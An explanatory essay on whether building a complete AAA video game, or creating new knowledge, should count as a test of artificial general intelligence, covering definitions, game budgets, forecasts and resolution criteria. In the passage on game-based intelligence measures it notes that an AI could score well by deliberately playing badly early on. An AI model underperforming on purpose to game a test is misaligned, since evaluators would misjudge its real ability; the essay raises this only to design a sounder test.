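# Tests for artificial general intelligence: building a complete AAA video game or creating new knowledge

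## What AGI is meant to name, and what a AAA game is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI with roughly the breadth of human intellectual ability. People who forecast AGI disagree about what would show that it had arrived. Some would accept a very large finished product, such as a blockbuster video game built entirely by an AI. Others reply that such work only automates what people already know how to do, and that a generally intelligent system must discover something nobody knew.

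The term AGI has been used from the beginning with two different emphases, getting work done and learning. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who had in mind systems usable almost anywhere that "a human intelligence would otherwise be needed". Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001 as the title for a book about systems that could learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were created. Neither description mentions discoveries that would be new to humanity.

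### What a test can settle

An operational test is a procedure whose observable outcome decides whether a term applies. In a driving test, for example, an examiner works through a list, and the result decides who counts as a qualified driver, regardless of anyone's theory of good driving. The best-known candidate for machine intelligence is Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge converses with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a machine. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects that this leaves the decision to human judges who have no clear definition or protocol. A usable test needs an outcome that different observers would interpret the same way.

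What a test result proves depends on how the tested ability relates to AGI. An ability is a necessary condition if every AGI must have it. A system that fails is then not an AGI, but one that passes may be a narrow program that also has the ability. An ability is a sufficient condition if anything that has it is an AGI. A system that passes is then an AGI, but one that fails may still be an AGI. Many abilities are neither necessary nor sufficient. Passing is then only evidence of AGI, and its strength depends on how much more likely an AGI is to pass than a system that isn't one. For example, someone who gives a system a 10% chance of being an AGI, and thinks an AGI is five times as likely to pass as anything else, should raise that estimate to about 36% after a pass.

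Building a AAA game is a finished-product test, which an AI passes by delivering a single large, complete, usable piece of work. The test makes most sense as a sufficient condition for general intelligence. The knowledge-creation view states a necessary condition, that an AI is generally intelligent only if it can produce new knowledge independently. The two claims are compatible, and together they imply that any AI able to build such a game could also produce new knowledge. Anyone who doubts this has to give up one of the claims.

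### Three families of definition

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed definition based on breadth of ability. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the range of its abilities and its level in each. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from a century of test results by working out which abilities vary together. The paper leaves out bodily skills, divides the rest into ten domains and gives each a tenth of the total score. Only a score of 100% counts as AGI. Many of the tasks are easy for people, such as spotting which flat pattern cannot be folded into a given cube, working out an unstated card-sorting rule from simple feedback, or recalling the name of someone met yesterday.

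| Domain (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

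*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) gives GPT-5's total as 58% rather than 57%, but the difference matters much less than the figure's age. In August 2026, GPT-4 and GPT-5 were still the only models on the website of Hendrycks and colleagues, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), published that November, still relies on their table. So 57% describes a model from 2025 and doesn't show how much distance is left today. The figure is also less exact than it looks, because Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks instead of setting a fixed exam, and they expect people to do the grading themselves and sometimes reach different totals.

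Adding up the domain scores can also let strength in one domain hide failure in another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing from one session to the next can be generally intelligent, however well it scores in other domains. GPT-5 would get zero under a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten domain scores and takes the tenth root. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this and recommend publishing the whole profile beside the total. The objection seems right about intermediate scores, but it does not apply to the definition, because a threshold of 100% requires a full score in every domain.

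For the dispute over games and discoveries, what the definition omits matters more than how it calculates a score. None of its ten domains includes a project lasting months or a discovery, so an AI could in principle score 100% without having done either. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which rates AGI definitions against a set of criteria, gives this one high marks for fixing the domains in advance, so that nobody can narrow the list after seeing what a system does well. It gives the definition lower marks for excluding autonomous agency while leaving unclear whether it is enough for an AI to perform when prompted.

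Burnell and colleagues propose a different list of ten faculties, which includes attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). They would compare each AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. They would keep the tasks private to prevent contamination, which occurs when a test's answers, or hints of them, appear in a model's training data. This is still a plan, and the profiles they show are of hypothetical systems. They discuss both of the contested abilities but put them outside the ten. They don't list creativity separately because judgments of quality are subjective, especially when the work is entirely new, and they regard end-to-end trials on real work as a complement to cognitive testing. They also want to test the whole system, including the harness, which is the software around a model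 that gives it tools, memory and instructions. They acknowledge that a model's measured intelligence then depends partly on what engineers have built around it.

A second family of definitions is based on economic value. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Unlike the ten-part score, this definition requires autonomy, and it measures systems against the labour market instead of the mind of one educated adult. "Most" could be counted by occupations, hours or wages, and the charter has no rule for choosing among them. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restates the company's mission to make AGI benefit everyone but does not repeat the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues object to economic definitions in general because a narrow technology like the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent. This objection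 is stronger against a profit target, such as the $100 billion that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered, than against the charter, which compares performance across many kinds of work. Building a AAA game could not be enough to meet the charter's standard, because game-making is a small part of the economy. It would be evidence of AGI, and the strength of that evidence would depend on how much the trades involved in making a game resemble other work.

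Chollet's paper is the main source for the third family, which measures how efficiently a system learns. He defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency over some scope of tasks. A system is more intelligent if it masters less familiar tasks with less built-in knowledge and experience. Two programs that play chess equally well can therefore differ greatly in intelligence if one learned from fifty games and the other from fifty million. He argues that with unlimited data, developers can train a system to any level of skill, so a high score is weak evidence that it can generalize. He concludes that skill at a single task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is itself to acquire new skills across a broad range.

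Critics of such arguments often complain that whenever a machine does something clever, people move the goalposts and deny that it was thinking. Chollet replies that we can infer intelligence from skill in people but not in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used a general ability to learn it, whereas a chess program's skill may come from the intelligence of its programmers. If he is right, a finished video game would prove little until we knew how much game-making had gone into the AI's training. His standard is still less demanding than the knowledge-creation view's, because the task only has to be new to the learner, and other people may have solved it long ago. ARC, the puzzle benchmark he built on this idea, uses puzzles whose answers its makers already know.

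### What makes a game AAA

"AAA", pronounced "triple-A", is a games industry label with no formal definition. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority described it in 2023 when it ruled against Microsoft's purchase of the publisher Activision. Its *Overview of our conclusions* says that people often use the label for the most desirable and popular games, "reflecting large investment in development and marketing", and gives Call of Duty and World of Warcraft as examples. Popularity and marketing are thus part of the ordinary meaning. If an AI made a game of the same size and polish that nobody promoted and few people bought, the industry might not call it AAA.

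The best-known cost figures come from the CMA's final report, *Anticipated acquisition by Microsoft of Activision Blizzard, Inc* (2023), as reported by the games press. GamesRadar+'s *The total cost of the biggest games now reportedly tops $1 billion* puts the development of a major AAA game approved at that time at about $200 million. TechPlugged's *Major Publishers Reveal Shocking Costs of Over a Billion Dollars* adds that Call of Duty had passed $300 million in development costs. The billion-dollar figure in both headlines rests on what publishers told a regulator, as TheGamer makes clear. According to GamesRadar+, it includes marketing and promotion as well as development and applies only to the biggest franchises, so a few hundred million dollars is the better guide to the work an AI would have to do.

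Head counts are harder to find because publishers spread the work over many firms. Activision told the CMA that each Call of Duty needs "almost 1.5 lead studios", according to GamesRadar+'s *Activision says it develops so much content for Call of Duty*, and support studios assist them. The same article gives a figure of 20 to 30 partners for a larger game. Three main studios share the series so that a new game can come out every year, which suggests about three years of work on each. Sony gave more exact figures for The Last of Us Part II in the American court case over the same merger, and they became readable because the redactions failed. The game cost $220 million and took about 70 months, with a peak of about 200 full-time staff. Even at peak staffing throughout, that would be fewer than 1,200 person-years, excluding contractors.

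Hendrycks and colleagues measure an AI against one well-educated adult, and explicitly not against the combined skills of all such adults. No single adult can make a AAA game. An AI that can't make one either might still match any individual on the team, so making a AAA game is a poor requirement for human-level AI.

The money pays for very different kinds of work. Programmers write the code that draws the world, moves the characters and connects the players, usually on top of a game engine, a shared base of software for graphics, physics and input. Artists model the places and objects, and animators create the characters' movements, often from recordings of actors. Writers supply the story and dialogue, and sound teams add voices, music and effects. Designers set the rules, levels and difficulty, and keep adjusting them as they watch people play. Each trade depends on the others. If a designer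 raises the height of a jump, someone may have to rebuild half the rooms in a level and redo the animation. Testers then look for faults in a game too large for any one of them to see in full. The last step is certification, in which a console maker checks a nearly finished version against its own technical rules, such as what must happen when a controller disconnects during play. A game that fails can't be released on that console until the developer fixes it.

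Grand Theft Auto VI is the most prominent recent case. Rockstar Games released it on 19 November 2026 for PlayStation and Xbox, but not yet for PC. Rockstar's *Grand Theft Auto VI Shatters Entertainment Box Office Records* (2026) reports first-day retail sales of $3.79 billion, by the company's own estimate, and a score of 99 on Metacritic, a site that combines critics' reviews. The announcement gives no budget or head count. The figure of $250 million or more that TechPlugged takes from the CMA's report dates from 2023, before anyone could know the final cost. The game came out more than 13 years after Grand Theft Auto V, but that gap doesn't show how long the work took, because Rockstar also made Red Dead Redemption 2 in between.

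The last stretch of the schedule is better documented. International Business Times' *GTA 6 Sales Smash Records With $3.79 Billion on Day One* (2026) reports that Rockstar first aimed for autumn 2025, then for 26 May 2026, and finally for November. Although the studio had been making open-world games since 2001, it said it needed the final delay of almost six months to reach "the level of polish you have come to expect and deserve", according to International Business Times' *GTA 6 Release Date Is Locked to November 2026*.

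## The case for a finished product as the test

The AAA-game test seems to have no founding paper or standard wording. Versions of it appear in forecasts and online commentary, usually as something AI will do by a certain year. The clearest is *AI Will Ship a AAA Game AUTONOMOUSLY by 2030!* by the commentator David Shapiro, who predicts that by 2030 an AI will make a complete AAA game from a prompt, with a person giving only the final sign-off. He expects AI to make smaller products first: online shops in 2026, technical books in 2027, mobile banking apps in 2028 and indie games in 2029.

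Shapiro relies mainly on growth in the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. He says it has reached several hours and doubles every four to seven months. Whether this leads to a AAA game by 2030 depends on how one measures the game's size as a task. The Last of Us Part II took about 70 months, or roughly 12,000 working hours for someone who stayed from start to finish. An AI that could manage four-hour tasks at the start of 2026 would need between eleven and twelve doublings to manage 12,000-hour ones, which it would reach between late 2029 and late 2032. This assumes that many copies of the AI can share the rest of the work. If the whole game counts as a single task of about two million hours, the range is 2032–2037. Shapiro also describes a "conservative" future in which AI becomes 3,000 times more capable within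 a decade. If he means the time horizon, four hours would grow to 12,000 only around 2036. So 2030 is possible on his numbers, but near the optimistic end.

Elon Musk has endorsed a much bolder claim. Early in 2026 Guillermo Rauch, who runs the web-development company Vercel, posted that there was a "non-zero chance" that you could "generate your own GTA 6 in a few minutes" before Rockstar released the real one. Musk replied "Yeah", according to GTA BOOM's *Elon Musk thinks AI could let you make your own GTA 6*, and added that AI would work out which game each player wanted without being asked. Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, called "text-to-GTA" the next logical step after text-to-image and text-to-video, although Creative Bloq's *The Elon Musk vs GTA VI controversy explained* assumes that he was joking. Creative Bloq also reports that Musk promised in late 2025 that his company xAI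 would release a "great AI-generated video game" by the end of 2026. Rauch's deadline passed on 19 November, when GTA VI came out, but that doesn't refute him, because he claimed only a non-zero chance.

Shapiro and Musk are both predicting a product, and neither Shapiro's written summary nor Musk's replies mention AGI. Anyone who wants to use a AAA game as a test of general intelligence needs a further argument, which would go roughly as follows.

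### Why a finished game might be enough

A AAA game combines programming, art, animation, writing, sound and design. An AI that was excellent at one of these and poor at the rest would produce something hardly anyone would buy. Breadth matters because AI researchers have previously mistaken a single skill for a sign of general intelligence. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the AI-risk research institute MIRI, cites Newell and colleagues, who wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor". In 1976 I. J. Good still thought a program of grandmaster strength would bring superhuman machine intelligence very close. Computers later overtook the best human players without becoming generally intelligent.

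A similar shortcut is harder to imagine for a whole game, because each trade would need its own, though it isn't impossible. MIRI's other example is Google's driverless car, which depended on precise road maps that the company had made beforehand. A company could likewise prepare a production line of specialised tools that could only make games.

The parts of a game also have to fit together over a project that lasts years. Suppose later work depends on 1,000 earlier decisions. If an AI gets each one right 99% of the time and never corrects a mistake, its chance of getting them all right is about 0.004%. Even at 99.9%, the chance is only 37%. Human teams aren't that reliable either, but they finish games because they notice and fix their mistakes. Unlike a large collection of short tasks, a long project tests whether an AI can do the same.

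*Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), in which a forecaster scores their own predictions, illustrates the gap between doing each part of a project and completing all of it. In August 2026, the forecaster felt that AI agents, which use tools to take many steps towards a goal, could probably do every part of organising a child's birthday party. But there was no clear public case of an agent organising a whole one. Organising a wedding with 100 guests seemed far out of reach because the agents' judgment and reliability weren't good enough.

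The third reason to take a finished game seriously as a test is that it is judged by people who paid for it. An examiner may be lenient or may reward whatever is easiest to measure, but a buyer who finds a game dull has no reason to pretend otherwise. This reason is probably the weakest part of the argument, because sales depend on marketing and famous names as well as quality, and good games sometimes fail. Strauss Zelnick, the chief executive of Rockstar's parent company Take-Two, argues in GamesRadar+'s *GTA 6 CEO says AI will make creating games easier* that "making a big hit" will be as hard as ever. If he is right, an AI could match a professional studio and still never have a hit. A better test than sales is whether buyers accept the game as a normal commercial release.

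Contamination is a danger with any published benchmark, but an AI can't have memorised the finished version of a game that doesn't exist yet. It can still imitate, however. Axios' *The video game industry's new cheat code* (2026) reported in August that current models could really only remake existing games, because they rely on past data such as video clips of old ones. Anything that looked original took many expensive rounds of prompting. In Eastern Eye's *Elon Musk will be first to lose his job to AI*, Zelnick makes the more general complaint that AI systems look backwards because they learn from existing data.

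Supporters of the test can reply that human studios also make many sequels, including GTA VI. If a human team's game doesn't have to be original to count as AAA, it would be odd to demand originality from an AI's. This seems right as long as the test is about matching human work, but it means a finished game wouldn't show the kind of originality that the knowledge-creation view requires.

Finally, anyone can play the game for thirty hours and see whether it works, without knowing how the AI functions or having a theory of intelligence, whereas only a few specialists can tell whether a new mathematical proof is correct and important. Players can't see how much of the work humans did, so a workable test would need rules about human help.

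### Earlier tests based on work

In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed replacing Turing's imitation game with an employment test, which would measure whether AI programs could do the jobs that people do for a living. Critics at the time complained that Turing's test depended too much on language and had no grounding in the physical world, as Cohen (2005) reports in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* The sample jobs in Nilsson's lecture slides include receptionist, housekeeping cleaner, financial examiner and computer programmer. He required only that programs be able to automate such jobs, partly because many of the jobs would probably disappear anyway.

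MIRI suggests making this precise with a fixed list of jobs and a vocational exam for each, and admits that probably no single person could pass them all. A AAA game covers far fewer occupations than such a list, but making one requires combining their work into a single product, which separate exams wouldn't test.

MIRI traces the coffee test to 2007, when Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak predicted that no robot would ever make coffee in a stranger's home. Ben Goertzel and colleagues turned this into a test in which a robot must enter an average American home, find the coffee and the machine, and work out what the buttons do. Foresight Institute's *AI: how close are we?* treats the test as shorthand for the complexity and adaptability that a useful robot needs, and as a lower standard than Nilsson's. Unlike a list of jobs, the coffee test puts the robot in an unfamiliar kitchen, so engineers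 can't program every movement in advance. Making a AAA game takes much more skill, but a developer could spend years preparing an AI for that one assignment.

In 2023, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman proposed a test in which an AI receives $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million by inventing a product, planning an online business, finding a manufacturer and selling the product. According to Fortune (2023), the test is meant to measure whether an AI can set goals, plan and carry out complex tasks, since chatbots can pass Turing's test by imitation. Suleyman called this ability "artificial capable intelligence". He predicted that AI would be creating and selling products autonomously within two years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test*.

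Hackaday (2023) objected that most people would fail Suleyman's test, and that a simple spreadsheet script could pass it by picking mutual funds, given enough time. The first objection is correct, so passing the test can't be a requirement for human-level intelligence. The second is weaker, because at 7% a year the money would take about 34 years to grow tenfold, and a fund portfolio isn't a product. But it does show that you can tell very little from a sum of money about how someone earned it. A game is better evidence in this respect, because judges can examine it directly.

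Gary Marcus, a critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, chose ten tasks instead of one. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of them by then. They wanted concrete predictions that a panel of judges could settle, and they agree that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if AI succeeds, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000.

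Ordinary adults can do four of the tasks: follow a new film and answer questions about it, do the same with a new novel, write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts, and learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.

Two tasks call for expert skill: writing sound legal briefs and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description. The other four are at the limit of human ability: writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that software can check. Marcus and Brundage wouldn't accept ten unrelated systems, but they allow some tailoring, with perhaps $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks for each task. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the result wouldn't depend on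 progress in robotics.

The bet allows two failures, so Brundage could win without any AI making a scientific discovery. New knowledge is therefore only one of several signs of general intelligence in the bet. An AI can also do each task separately, whereas a AAA game would require something like the code and the screenplay in the same piece of work, along with many things that aren't on the list.

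Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and educator, was more worried about developers who tune their models to tests they already know. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (Ng, 2026) describes the Turing-AGI test, in which a judge designs several days of work that an AI or a skilled professional could do on a computer with internet access. Neither knows in advance what the work will be. The judge might train them as call-centre operators, then have them take calls and respond to feedback. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human. Ng also hopes the test will reduce hype, because companies that promise AGI within a few quarters usually have a much lower standard in mind.

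The AAA-game test has no such surprise. Everyone knows the assignment in advance, so AI developers can spend years collecting game code, artwork and design documents and training an AI on them. Supporters may say that a AAA game is so large and varied that no amount of preparation could replace real ability. That may be true if ability means getting work done, but it doesn't answer Chollet's objection that enough training can produce skill without intelligence.

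### Making a game and playing one

Researchers have used games to test AI for decades, but mostly by having the AI play them. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, explain how playing could measure general intelligence. They start from a formula by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

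$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu(\pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is the AI, $\mu$ is one environment in the set $E$, and $V_\mu(\pi)$ is the total reward the AI can expect to earn there. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simpler environments count for more. Nobody can compute the weighted total, because no general procedure finds the shortest program.

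Schaul and colleagues make the measure practical by limiting the environments to games written in a special description language. They replace $K$ with the length of a game's description plus the logarithm of the time it takes to run. A tester draws games at random, favouring simpler ones, and averages the AI's scores. The AI has a fixed amount of time for each game and decides when to stop practising and start the scored part. If the test instead rewarded improvement between early and late attempts, an AI could do well by deliberately playing badly at first. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) similarly use a description language to test language models in *GVGAI-LLM*. They can create new arcade-style games quickly, which makes it harder for models to succeed by overfitting to old ones.

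A player is given the rules, the goal and the score and has to learn how to do well, whereas someone making a game has to invent all three, and no score shows whether the result is fun. Playing an unseen game is mainly a test of learning, while making a game lets an AI draw on everything in its training. Schaul and colleagues say their test covers creativity only as far as it helps the AI solve the problem, so a very good player might still be a poor designer.

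Julian Togelius of New York University, one of the paper's co-authors, returned to the subject with other colleagues in 2026. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* summarises their argument that programming is a kind of game, with clear rules and goals and immediate feedback from testing. Models are good at it because they have trained on so much code. They have seen far less of games as sequences of situations and moves, and they do badly at unfamiliar ones. Togelius and his colleagues propose a test in which an AI must play any of the top 100 games on Steam or Apple's App Store after only as much playing time as a person needs. They wrote that the field was "nowhere near solving" this, as Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* reports. In NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, Togelius discusses the paradox that models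 can write a playable game from a single prompt but can't play one.

Models have since become much better players. According to Planned Obsolescence, Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps, and Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in June in about 50 hours. Both games are old and have plenty of guides online. In the newer Slay the Spire 2, an agent with a harness built for the game won six of ten runs at the easiest difficulty and none of 21 runs at a harder one.

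ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of Chollet's benchmark, avoids the problem of guides by using small games made for the benchmark. In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, an interview from the spring, Gregory Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation said that models scored poorly because they often mistook an unfamiliar game for one they knew, such as Pac-Man. The best model scored about 0.5% at the launch in March. In September the foundation reported, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, that Astra had scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing context. The games are tiny compared with the bestsellers on Steam, so these results don't meet Togelius's standard, but they make his description of models as hopeless players out of date.

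Making a AAA game would probably require some skill at playing games too. To set the difficulty without human testers, an AI would have to play its new game and judge how it would feel to a newcomer. But it would already know the rules, a large advantage over an ordinary player, so even a very good AAA game would be weaker evidence that an AI can learn something unfamiliar than a few hours of playing a game it had never seen.

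## How to state the AAA-game test so that it can be judged

On 9 November 2026 Felix Rieseberg, a developer at the AI company Anthropic, announced that its new model Claude Fable 5.2 had made a shooter called Saltline from a single prompt. According to *Разработчики игр напряглись* (2026), he asked for "something that looks visually like it can keep up with AAA", but also wanted a very small game, "like a tiny level". Saltline could count as a AAA game if AAA is a standard of graphics, but it would fall far short if AAA is a matter of size.

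The phrase "an AI makes a AAA game" is too vague to judge. It leaves open how long the prompt may be, how much people may help, whether the AI may use existing engines and bought assets, and how much computing and how many attempts it gets. It also leaves open how original and good the game must be, who judges it, and by when. Forecasters call the written conditions that settle a question its resolution criteria. Any gap in them is a loophole, usually for a developer who wants to claim a pass but sometimes for a sceptic who wants to deny one.

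### The Manifold question

The 2023 question *By 2029, will an AI be able to generate Video Games* on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, is close to the AAA-game test. It concerns "AA" games, an equally informal label for the work of mid-sized studios. A single AI system must be able to take "an arbitrary prompt" and produce a game of that quality in any genre that existed in 2023. The examples include a multiplayer shooter set in zero gravity and a puzzle game based on perspective and time. The AI doesn't have to be public, "as long as it's confirmed to exist".

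The word "arbitrary" makes the Manifold question much harder to satisfy than it looks, because the AI must succeed with whatever prompt someone else chooses. A demonstration like Saltline shows only that an AI can make a good-looking game from at least one prompt, which wouldn't be enough even if the game were brilliant.

The creator, who doesn't bet on the question, has clarified it twice. In July 2025 he confirmed that "any genre" includes puzzle games, which some traders considered by far the hardest genre. In August he accepted world models, which generate an interactive scene frame by frame instead of writing a game's code. One trader questioned this because such a game might need a data-centre chip to run at 30 frames per second. The published updates don't address whether that would matter, and they don't set a quality threshold. One trader wondered whether a puzzle game needs a well-designed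 learning curve or only has to run and contain what was requested in the prompt. The second standard is easier to judge, but many bad games would meet it.

The price on Manifold was 44% in April 2025, 33% by late May, 44% again by December, and 35% in June 2026, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*. These swings probably mean little. Only about 30 people had traded by the spring of 2025, and 134 by June 2026, so a few determined buyers could move the price. One game developer commented that it would never happen, but declined to bet on something that would take four years to pay out.

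Another question by the same creator offers a more informative comparison. It has almost the same wording but is about indie games, and it stood at 71% when the AA question stood at 35%. Changing one undefined label therefore made a difference of 36 percentage points, more than three times the gap between the highest and lowest of those AA prices.

Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, adapted several Manifold questions and gave a 75% chance that AI would make AA-quality games autonomously by the end of 2027. They say they expect faster progress than most forecasters do, but they also left out the requirement to handle any genre. They compare the AI's game with human work "in the same period" instead of work from 2023, so if studios use AI to make better games, an AI working alone has to meet a higher standard.

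### The prompt and the idea

Without a limit on the prompt, a person could write a thousand-page design document, with dialogue and level plans, and leave the AI only the production work. A word limit alone doesn't solve this, because a short prompt can point to a game that someone else has already designed. Tom's Hardware's *Il demande à une Claude Fable 5.2 de recréer Gears of War* reports that Matthew Berman, who makes videos about AI, got a playable shooter from Fable 5.2 with a three-line prompt. The prompt told it to reproduce a level of Gears of War: E-Day as faithfully as possible, so it relied on the design work that the game's studio had put into that level.

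Clubic's *Anthropic met à jour Claude pour l'empêcher de recréer des jeux vidéo* describes a more extreme case, in which hobbyists have AI agents reconstruct a game's source code from the program file. Without human intervention, the agents compare their version with the original byte by byte and keep working until the two match. The test therefore needs a rule on originality, because otherwise an AI could pass by copying a AAA game.

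Anthropic had to write such a rule in October 2026, when it changed the instructions for Claude Code, its programming assistant, to stop people from cloning games. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* (2026), the instructions forbid "a recreation of a specific existing game, even if it is renamed", but allow original games and games in an existing genre. The test should be about as strict, since human studios also work within genres.

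Some cases will still be borderline. Clubic mentions Fallout New York, a fan-made game with 117 locations and 112 characters. Its setting is new, but it keeps the wrist computer and other trappings of the Fallout series. If the series' owner had made it, people would call it a new game. For a game made by an AI, it seems safer to exclude any borrowed characters, places or story, because judges would otherwise have to estimate how much of the game's appeal came from the original.

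Someone other than the model's developer should write the prompt, and the developer shouldn't see it in advance. A developer who writes the prompt can try many ideas in private and publish the one that suits the model.

### People, engines and bought parts

Rieseberg's experiment was supposed to show what the model could do without human feedback. But ASCII.jp's *Fable 5.2凄すぎ！ コードだけで本格3Dゲームを生成、容量はわずか1.4MB* (2026) reports that the public version of Saltline includes about two hours of later adjustments, in which he changed the weapon models, the sound and the way the game progresses. Unusually, he also published the unadjusted version, so anyone can compare the two. When another developer had Fable 5.2 build an underwater scene from a 40-line prompt, Tom's Hardware's *Fable 5.2 creates an underwater world in a browser* could only assume that he had done "a few rounds of tweaking". Without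 a complete log of the work, outsiders have to guess how much a person contributed.

Forecasters also mean different things by "autonomous". Shapiro leaves a person only the final sign-off, but his written summary on daveshap uses the looser phrase "minimal human oversight". Ren and Khoja give a 70% chance that AI will make AAA games "~autonomously" by the end of 2029, while permitting a little "mostly non-technical human involvement, such as feedback or broad suggestions". This could allow a lot of human input, because a creative director's work is largely non-technical feedback. Someone who tells the AI fifty times which parts are dull has supplied much of the judgment that the test is meant to measure.

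A complete ban on human feedback would be unfair to the AI, because human studios watch people play their games and learn from it. A reasonable compromise is to let the AI recruit ordinary players who report what they experienced but don't propose changes.

Traders on the Manifold question disagreed about whether the AI should be allowed to use an existing game engine. One wanted it to write its own graphics and physics software, because thousands of people built the Unreal engine over decades and its templates already include working character controls. An independent game developer replied that most AA studios use someone else's engine, and that a ban on Unreal has no natural stopping point, since it could extend to physics libraries or the standard software for communicating with a graphics card. He had bet against the AI, so the rule he supported made his own bet more likely to lose.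 He seems right, since the test is meant to compare an AI with a studio that has the same tools.

He would also allow fonts and other minor components, but not ready-made 3D models or game templates. Without such a limit, an AI could buy a finished town, a cast of characters and a working combat system, then join them together. It could even hire several hundred artists and programmers if its budget were large enough. Managing a AAA production that way would be impressive, but people would have made the game.

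### Money and attempts

Berman's run lasted almost 44 hours and would have cost about $14,710 at Anthropic's public prices. A typical AAA development budget of $200 million would pay for about 13,600 such runs. A developer with no spending limit can therefore make up for low reliability by running the system many times. If the test doesn't guarantee a reasonable budget, a sceptic can cite a cheap failure as evidence that AI can't do it. Ren and Khoja allow $100,000 of computing for an AI-written mathematics paper but set no figure for games.

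The number of attempts can change the result even more. Suppose that an AI produces an acceptable game in 2% of its runs. The chance that at least one of 100 independent runs succeeds is

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87.$$

A developer who makes many attempts and publishes only the successful one can truthfully say that the AI made the game alone from one prompt, although the AI fails 98% of the time. Even allowing the best of 10 attempts, which one Manifold trader thought reasonable, would raise the AI's chance of passing from 2% to 18%.

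If a person picks the winner from the AI's 100 games, the AI and the person have passed the test together. Playing all 100 would take 3,000 hours if each game lasts 30 hours, and the person would need to be able to tell a good game from a bad one. Designers use the same skill when they decide which ideas to keep.

An AI can make 100 drafts and choose among them itself, as studios do with prototypes, but it then has to judge them well. Suppose 2 of the 100 drafts are acceptable, and the AI approves 90% of acceptable drafts and 5% of bad ones. On average it would approve 1.8 acceptable games and 4.9 bad ones, so a game it approved would have only a 27% chance of being acceptable. The test should therefore require the AI to deliver one game for each prompt, and the budget should include everything it discarded.

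### Cotra's two forecasts

Ajeya Cotra, the forecaster who writes Planned Obsolescence, published two forecasts there in January 2026 about a much smaller version of the test. In both game-design forecasts, the AI starts from a single high-level paragraph, and the deadline is 11:59 pm Pacific time on 31 December.

She gave about an 80% chance that AI could make a decent visual novel, a simple game in which the player reads a story and makes choices. The novel had to offer at least two hours of play and match the "trashiest" visual novels on the online store Steam that still work and have at least dozens of buyers. She gave only about a 20% chance that AI could make a much better game. An original text adventure would count if it had at least ten hours of play and was as good as Counterfeit Monkey, a well-regarded wordplay game. So would an original visual novel "decidedly better" than Long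 Live the Queen.

Cotra's choice to name particular games is a good idea, because anyone can play them and see what she has in mind. But she is the only judge of whether a new game is as good as Counterfeit Monkey. That's fine for someone keeping track of their own forecasts, but a company couldn't use it to prove anything to the public. In doubtful cases, she assumes the AI may spend about what a person would charge for the same job. She doesn't expect this to matter often, because an AI usually either can't do a task at any realistic price or can do it very cheaply.

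Cotra scored the forecasts in August with help from two AI models, Sol and Fable. According to Planned Obsolescence (2026), both models thought AI had probably already made the cheap visual novel, and pointed to games on Steam whose makers advertise them as almost entirely the work of AI. Cotra suspected most of these had involved human iteration beyond one paragraph, but she still thought a good general-purpose harness could probably produce a game that met her strict conditions. Both models agreed that AI had clearly not reached the level of Counterfeit Monkey.

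She bases her "probably" on advertisements and on the likely result of an experiment that she doesn't report running. Advertisements are weak evidence, because "made with AI" could mean that someone wrote one paragraph or spent months directing the model. The experiment would be far better evidence, and it would take little work, since someone would only have to write a paragraph, run the model and spend a couple of hours reading the result.

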